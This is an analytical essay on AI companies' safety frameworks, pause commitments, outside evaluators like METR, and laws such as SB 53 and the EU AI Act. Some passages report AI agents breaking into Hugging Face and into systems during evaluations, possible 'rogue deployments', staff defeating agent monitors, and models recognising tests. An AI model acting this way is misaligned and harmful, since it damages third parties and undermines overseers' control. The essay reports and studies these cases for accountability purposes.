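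Neither rule requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that led Anthropic to change the policy. The rules also don't require a delay for a model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate AI research. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. The clarification adds no commitment, because a company can pause without a policy that allows it.

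Other revisions to Anthropic's policy strengthened some commitments and loosened others. In 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it introduced its stronger safeguards, it stopped requiring them to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. In April 2026 it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group with access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic records changes like these in a public log. Stelling and colleagues say that without such logs, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a weakened promise.

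OpenAI kept its rule but added an exception. In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would release only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. Since April 2025, the rule has allowed OpenAI to release a High model only once the model's risks are "sufficiently minimized". The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

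*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the danger had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

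OpenAI's wording is stricter than Anthropic's when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is common. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can show that a rival has changed the situation, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has good evidence about its rivals. But the phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves OpenAI free to decide that a risk is small enough, so it may never need the exception.

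The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. The original Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, an argument that the blogger Zvi found entirely unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers a related risk, harmful manipulation, which has its own risk tiers, as do loss of control, weapons and cyberattack. OpenAI (2026) says the document explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, so those laws may have led the company to restore some of what it had removed.

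OpenAI's main framework is due to change again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that recent events had made it more urgent to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and release. If the new framework makes these protections firm requirements, it would close the gap left by a High rule that applies only at release.

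In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause further development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 revision, the company added that its decision to adopt the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse this "backsliding".

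In its 2025 framework, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached critical risk, and to withhold any model at high risk until it had reduced the danger. It set these levels according to whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The commitment therefore already depended partly on other companies, because Meta's model would not be unique if somebody else had released one that gave criminals the same help. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta among the companies that have since weakened their pledges, although it also credits Meta's newer framework with more detail on how threats could arise.

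The institute's reviewers said the changes moved the goalposts and had undermined safety frameworks generally. That is a fair description of the pause clauses, since the companies have become less willing to say that they would stop because of the danger, but it doesn't fit everything in the documents. The companies have also become more willing to describe the danger. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation and misalignment, and Anthropic publishes much more about its reasoning than it did in 2023.

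### Whether one company should stop alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to the public comes from all AI companies combined. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

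To see when this argument works, suppose that only two companies, Alder and Birch, build frontier models. Alder's models have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Birch has weaker safeguards, and its models have a 3% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe each year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%.

If Alder stops and Birch carries on as before, the risk falls to 3%, so stopping helps. Anthropic's argument holds only if Birch becomes more dangerous when Alder leaves. That could happen if Birch gained Alder's customers and engineers, or no longer had a careful competitor to match. If Birch's risk rose to 5%, Alder would have made the world more dangerous by stopping. But Birch might also slow down once nobody was close behind it, or the government might step in after seeing a leading company stop. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of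 the size of these effects.

The argument also gets weaker as Alder's own model gets more dangerous. Suppose Alder can't reduce the risk from its next model below 4%. If both companies continue, the total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97, or about 7%. This is worse than the 5% risk if Alder stops, even with Birch at its most reckless. A pause clause is meant for models like this, which their developers can't make safe. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports staying in the industry with a fairly safe model better than it supports going ahead with a dangerous one.

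Critics reply that if every company's promise depends on what its rivals do, all their standards can fall together. Stelling and colleagues warn that this can happen under frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have strong safeguards and a 1% risk each, for a total of about 2%. Each has promised to keep its safeguards for as long as the other does. Alder hears a rumour that Birch is about to release a model without safeguards. Alder can't check the rumour, so it relaxes its own safeguards and its risk rises to 3%. Birch notices and does the same. The total is now about 6%, and both companies can say they followed their policies. If Alder's promise had been unconditional, the total would have been about 4% even if the rumour were true.

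Promises that depend on rivals can also raise standards. If Birch knows that dropping its safeguards would free Alder to drop its own, and that Alder's models could then harm Birch too, it has a reason to keep them. Under Anthropic's policy, the company will make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do this. For such promises to hold, each company needs to be able to check on the others, and to keep its safeguards when it can't. Embedded evaluators could help with this, but Anthropic's appendix leaves the company free to continue when the evidence is unclear.

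Writers also disagree about whether Anthropic's revision of its policy was honest. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to keep a promise it won't follow, although they worry that rivals will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A warning in the text makes a revision legitimate, but a promise that a company withdraws when it becomes hard to keep gave little assurance to the people who relied on it.

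Anthropic's later behaviour complicates its argument against stopping alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called such delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had prompted this one. If Anthropic can delay training by six weeks on its own, it could presumably commit in advance to doing so, for example whenever a model crosses a threshold before its safeguards are ready. A delay that short would be unlikely to give a careless rival the lead, so the argument against stopping alone would hardly apply.

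Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The company thinks rules against releasing dangerous models may also need to address how fast research proceeds. Its current policy sets a threshold for research that has become too fast, but the only delays it requires at that threshold depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

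## Who can hold a company to its commitments?

A safety promise restrains an AI company only if someone can detect a breach and then stop the company or penalize it. In 2026, employees and outsiders invited by the companies could see the most. American states could impose fines, but they knew less, and the fines were tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The table roughly summarises the main checks at the start of December 2026.

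| Check | What it can see | Power to stop a release | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officers and advisory groups | Test results, before anyone else | Limited | None fixed in advance |
| Boards, trusts and foundations | Mostly what executives report | Yes, at least on paper | Executives could lose their jobs |
| Employees | Their own part of the work | No | Bad publicity or an investigation |
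| Embedded evaluators | Most internal evidence on risk | No | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Whatever auditors can inspect | No | Bad publicity |
| Investors | Public filings | Rarely | Lawsuits over misleading statements |
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Documents and models, on request | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

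### Executives and boards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend holding a model back, but executives can overrule it. Under the company's 2025 framework, the board's safety committee can ask for the records of such decisions, and the board can reverse them. This gives objectors recourse, provided the directors learn of the disagreement before the model goes on sale.

The board in turn answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which kept the right to appoint and remove directors when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would set aside shareholders' profits when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Few AI companies have a stronger formal internal check. But the foundation held about a quarter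 of the company's shares after the reorganisation, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's value also reduces the foundation's wealth.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to eventually elect a majority of the board. The trustees don't approve ordinary releases, so their main power is to choose directors who could replace the chief executive, which would be a slow way to stop an imminent release. The original design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

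Zvi thinks the requirements for approval by the safety chief, chief executive, board and trust are among the few parts of Anthropic's policy that matter much, since the company can rewrite the rest at any time. It is uncertain whether directors would use such powers. OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it couldn't run the company without its staff and took him back within five days, after most of them threatened to leave.

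### Employees who speak up

Employees may notice a broken promise that nobody has reported to the board. California's SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees for disclosing a serious danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

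This protection is fairly narrow. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across a problem while working on something else might not qualify. It protects disclosures to the authorities, or to managers and colleagues who can investigate, but not to journalists.

Some employees resign and go public instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, left in the autumn of 2026 and said the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Robinson, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs Is Broken*, thinks the problem lies deeper than particular rules or laws, in the companies' culture. If he is right, a whistleblower law will miss much of what worries him, because carelessness often breaks no rule that an employee could report.

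### Outside testers

By June 2026, METR had seen the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without alerting anyone. The attack was not identical to the danger METR had described, but it was closely related, and no company had any duty to act on METR's warning.

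Testers also attack the safeguards. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which staff tried to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The staff found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. This is more useful than asking a company whether its monitoring works, but both companies had agreed to be tested, and a company with worse monitoring might not agree.

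METR has to stay on good terms with the companies to keep its access. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though companies give it free use of their models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need the companies' money, but it would find their data much harder to replace.

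### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when the risk question depends on them.

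The right to publish matters as much as access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, but Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

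Only METR has this much access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level for evaluators who receive less information than METR but can publish without approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* mentions that OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. However, OpenAI's three-week exercise with METR was much shorter and narrower than the work of a standing team.

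Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He thinks the six evaluators will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each evaluator. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

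Bank examiners also work with a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic chose METR, which can only report what it finds. Congressman Ted Lieu raised a related problem when Amodei first made the promise. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Lieu welcomed the evaluators but said they would achieve little if the company couldn't control its models, and that he asked Amodei to certify that the company could switch the models off.

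Gathering records for outsiders can uncover problems that a company has missed. In July, after searching its test records, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that in August, staff gathering records for METR found transcripts the search had missed, which contained another break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without METR's request, it would probably have taken longer to find the January break-in.

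### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated 14 August and covering models up to 15 July, is a good test of what outside review can do, because a reviewer can examine its argument claim by claim. The table of contents outlines an argument that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause disaster by pursuing goals of their own. It has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the company has identified the important threats. A separate part lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

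Reviewers have a much harder time spotting what a report leaves out. The August report revealed that for 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that this affected 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. A setting meant only for Anthropic's employees had switched off the filters and the logs that would have shown what was happening.

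Anthropic later searched those conversations with Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 as suspicious, but the company found no clear case of malicious use. Its February report, published while the filters were still off, had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer of that report would have had little reason to ask about the platforms, and even an evaluator inside the company would have found no logs to check.

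Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic chose to describe it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits to being sceptical of such reports at first, but thinks Anthropic's contains a lot of alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, but a less candid company could have written a more reassuring report and received a better review.

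METR has reviewed several of these reports, with very different levels of access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated AI research. It said that, based on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. A simple pass or fail would not have shown that METR found the report's argument weak but thought its conclusion was right.

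*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Because they had no other data, they could test the company's reasoning much better than its facts.

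A different METR team had 11 weeks of internal data and interviews for its review of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on its threshold for automated research.

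METR could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed its policy's threshold, which is a doubling in the speed of overall AI progress. It estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that by her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, in a comment included in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under the policy, Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold.

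Readers can't easily judge between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his argument that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious concern, because a leaked method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk METR was measuring. A government reviewer with a duty of secrecy could see the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

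The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date the report covered, and had already tested a newer Claude model by then. A risk report every few months, with a review some months later, may show the public how well a company judged its last model, but it can't do much about the next one.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends some of these checks to companies that had accepted few of them, including Meta and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. If the auditors got anything like METR's access, outsiders would learn far more about xAI than they can from its published framework.

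President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps an angry president. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord in November but said voluntary promises could not be enough, because a single company that broke them could endanger the public.

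### Investors

Anthropic's stock market listing in November made the company answerable to public investors. American securities law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements in share offering documents if the statements matter to the value of the shares. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it follows a safety practice, a lawsuit could cost it far more than $1 million.

But securities law mainly punishes deception and does little to address danger. A company that warns investors it may weaken its safety policy protects itself against some lawsuits and remains free to weaken the policy. Anthropic's filing gives investors little to measure apart from the statement that each new Claude speeds up work on the next, and it has no separate figure for safety spending.

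Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, which excludes most of the public. Those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it possible for a modest group of investors to sue, though a court would probably give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

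### Laws with fines

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of the risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's breach of its own framework, but the law doesn't give the state power to block a release.

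A fine of $1 million is very small for a frontier company. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost roughly that much every 44 minutes. The fine alone would not deter a company in a hurry, but a court could find many violations, and a finding that a company had broken its safety promises would embarrass it in front of customers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. California added auditing laws in 2026, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Any of these could lose much of its force if Congress overrode state rules.

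The EU AI Act carries the heaviest penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which commits them to writing a safety framework and saying in advance what level of risk they would accept. Most large American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

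To see how much the size of a fine matters, suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, and following its framework would delay a model by 30 days. At $10 million a day, the delay would cost $300 million. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine for a single violation is $500,000 in California. In Europe the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, so the expected fine could be as high as $750 million, and following the framework would be cheaper. But regulators rarely impose the maximum on a first offender.

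Enforcement has barely begun. New York can't penalise anyone until January 2027, the Commission had held its powers for only four months by December 2026, and no fine under SB 53 appears to have been announced. The most forceful government action of the year, the June order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5, had nothing to do with a company's promises. The order shows that the federal government can stop a release, but companies can't plan their safeguards around that power because the government has published no test for when it will use it.

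### When companies write the rules

SB 53 and the European code are forms of management-based regulation, in which the state requires a company to write its own plan for controlling a risk and makes sure the company follows it. Food safety often works this way. A fish cannery lists the points where bacteria could get in, decides how to control each one, and keeps records that an inspector checks.

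Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), argue that flexible oversight suits AI better than fixed rules do. AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for a regulator to know in advance which designs are safe, and developers know much more than the regulator about their own products. A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was written for. Hiring software that is banned from using race might still discriminate by using postcodes. They compare a good rule to a dog's leash, which leaves room to explore but protects passers-by only if somebody holds it.

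The problem with holding companies to their own plans is that they can lower their promises. Suppose Alder's plan promises to block 99% of misuse attempts and it blocks 97%, while Birch promises 80% and blocks 85%. Birch's models let through five times as much misuse as Alder's, but only Alder has broken its plan. If the state simply enforces what companies have written, a cautious lawyer will advise Alder to promise less next year. SB 53 allows this, provided the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

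Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The campaigner Nathan Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic supported SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version. He defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. His position is understandable, because a company that could be fined for missing ambitious goals might stop publishing them. But keeping the documents separate also means that the state can enforce only the more modest one.

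Lawmakers can limit the problem by specifying some of what a plan must contain. The European code lists four risks that every signatory must address: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. These match the four risk tiers in OpenAI's framework of May 2026, which suggests such a list can influence what companies write.

Another answer is to have somebody judge whether the plan is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would do this for the largest companies. According to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, it covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to hire independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. These would assess whether a company's framework,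 if followed exactly, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, so Birch could no longer avoid trouble just by promising 80%.

amuseonx worries that too few organisations could do the assessments, which would leave companies waiting months for an appointment. There is some reason to think so. When Anthropic set up its evaluator scheme, METR was the only organisation that qualified for full access. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would rather have the government review the most advanced models itself. That would avoid a system in which companies hire their own inspectors, but the government would have to recruit experts whom AI companies can pay far more.

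### Amodei's five proposals

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a federal law with five main parts. The table compares them with what Anthropic was doing voluntarily at the time, as InfoCom and Mathur describe it.

| Proposed law | Anthropic's own practice |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments before a company trains a frontier model or uses it internally | Has begun to assess these risks |
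| Mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release | Invites outside testers, who can't block anything |
| Embedded evaluators at every frontier company | Six METR employees |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors | Trying a 14-day wait |
| No training or release beyond set capability levels unless safety has improved to match | Postponed its next model's training by at least six weeks |

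The biggest change under Amodei's plan would be a regulator's power to block a model before the company breaks its promise, whereas SB 53 lets California fine the company afterward. The regulator could block even a model that the company never meant to sell, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

The waiting period is easier to enforce than most safety rules, because an inspector can check a date more easily than an estimate of risk. But it applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might train a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and argue that none qualified. The company could also keep using its previous model for research during the wait. Anthropic's own trial is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, so it will provide limited evidence about how a 60-day wait would work.

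The proposal about capability levels depends on where each level lies and how much better the safeguards must be, and somebody still has to decide both. If each company decided for itself, the plan would have the same weakness as other rules that companies write for themselves. thezvi similarly argues that a determined company could make its risk assessments look good without making its models safer.

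Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed in most areas. This is a change from a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress in October, which would have overridden some state laws. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had obeyed every AI regulation. Liability could apply to failures that regulators didn't anticipate, but he thinks it can't ensure safety without regulation.

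He would combine the law with tighter limits on China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and American data centres. He reasons that a bigger lead would give American companies time to be careful. In the same essay, he asks Congress to pass bills on these controls, which may win votes more easily than the rest of his plan.

An AI bill would need Republican support to pass the new Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported the bill, it would need 4 Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that a strong bill would struggle to get that many votes, but that narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory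 incident reports, might have enough support in both parties. Congress could also attach AI rules to must-pass bills, which presidents are more reluctant to veto.

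## Have companies done what they promised?

AI companies have kept many of the promises that required little sacrifice, and in 2026 some also stopped work that was worth a lot of money. In only one case was the company clearly following a rule it had already published. In the others, companies stopped after accidents or because executives chose to hold back.

### The White House commitments of 2023

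In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangers, protect unreleased model weights, label AI-generated images and sound, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple the following July. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what all 16 had done by the end of 2024.

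The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 pairs of judgements. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

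The 16 companies satisfied an average of 53% of the 30 indicators. Apple satisfied 4 (13.3%). OpenAI satisfied 25 (83.3%), Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is a single indicator, which means little because the scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements. These last six companies averaged 74% and the other ten 41%, which is a more convincing gap. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on safety practices. Membership may have helped them, or companies that already took safety seriously may have been more likely to join.

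Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92.2%. That average is inflated because companies that don't make image or sound models got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none satisfied all three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because the other five companies could have satisfied at most two indicators each, which makes the maximum possible average 20.8% (10 of 48 points).

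A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little evidence in the company's own publications, not that the company broke its promise. They did not use leaks or press reports. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score the same as one that left them unprotected. Companies also have a better reason to stay silent about security than about most subjects, because a detailed description of their defenses would help attackers. The 17% is therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of how secure they are.

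The scoring was also generous because Wang and colleagues credited a company for a useful step even if it did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The study also can't show that the promises changed companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model would do that even without a promise.

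### Eight stops in 2026

A company faces a harder test when stopping is expensive. The table covers eight decisions from 2026. It leaves out Meta's delay of a Muse model, because the delay's length and trigger are unclear, and the June suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, because the American government ordered it.

| Decision | What prompted it | Rule that applied | What stopped | How long | Known cost | Who could verify it |
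|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Its skill at finding software flaws | None; the policy has no cyber threshold | General release | February to June | Much of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | Customers could see the wait but not the reason |
| OpenAI pauses training | July break-in at Hugging Face | No clear trigger | Some training for release; its largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Not published | OpenAI |
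| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | Possible, then confirmed, "Critical" cyber ability | Preparedness Framework | Internal work without stricter controls; wide access to full hacking abilities | Internal limits from 7 August; access limits from September | Not published | Outsiders can test the public version |
| Anthropic halts risky tests and training | Break-ins during evaluations | No clear trigger | Outside cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Not published | Outside testers, in part |
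| OpenAI pauses again | September incident during training | No clear trigger | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI trusted new safeguards | Not published | OpenAI |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | No published pass mark | October release | Successor out by 19 November | A missed launch | The public could see the missing model but not the tests |
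| Anthropic delays pre-training | No incident; a higher standard | None that required it | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks | Up to six weeks of its lead | Anthropic, and possibly METR's evaluators |
| Anthropic holds newer models | Misuse filters not ready | Unclear | General release of some models | Until the filters improve | Not published | Customers could see the wait but not the reason |

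The cost column is the least satisfactory because companies rarely publish what a pause costs them, and because a missed launch costs less if the next model is nearly ready.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause applied to work that prepared its latest models for release (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

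No threshold in OpenAI's framework clearly required this pause, because the thresholds concern what a model can do, and the attack was something OpenAI's agents had done. A company can also write rules about what its agents do, such as "if an agent gets out of a test, all similar training stops until an outside reviewer agrees that the containment works". With a rule like that, OpenAI's staff would have known what to do on 20 July, and outsiders would have known what to look for afterwards.

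The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra are the best example of a conditional commitment taking effect in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and the company applied this rule before it confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI gave ordinary customers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities.

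OpenAI began the release only two days after confirming the rating. It may have spent August preparing the safeguards, as a conditional commitment is supposed to make a company do, or it may have settled on the rating once the product was ready to sell. The dates are consistent with both explanations, and OpenAI itself assessed both the model and the safeguards.

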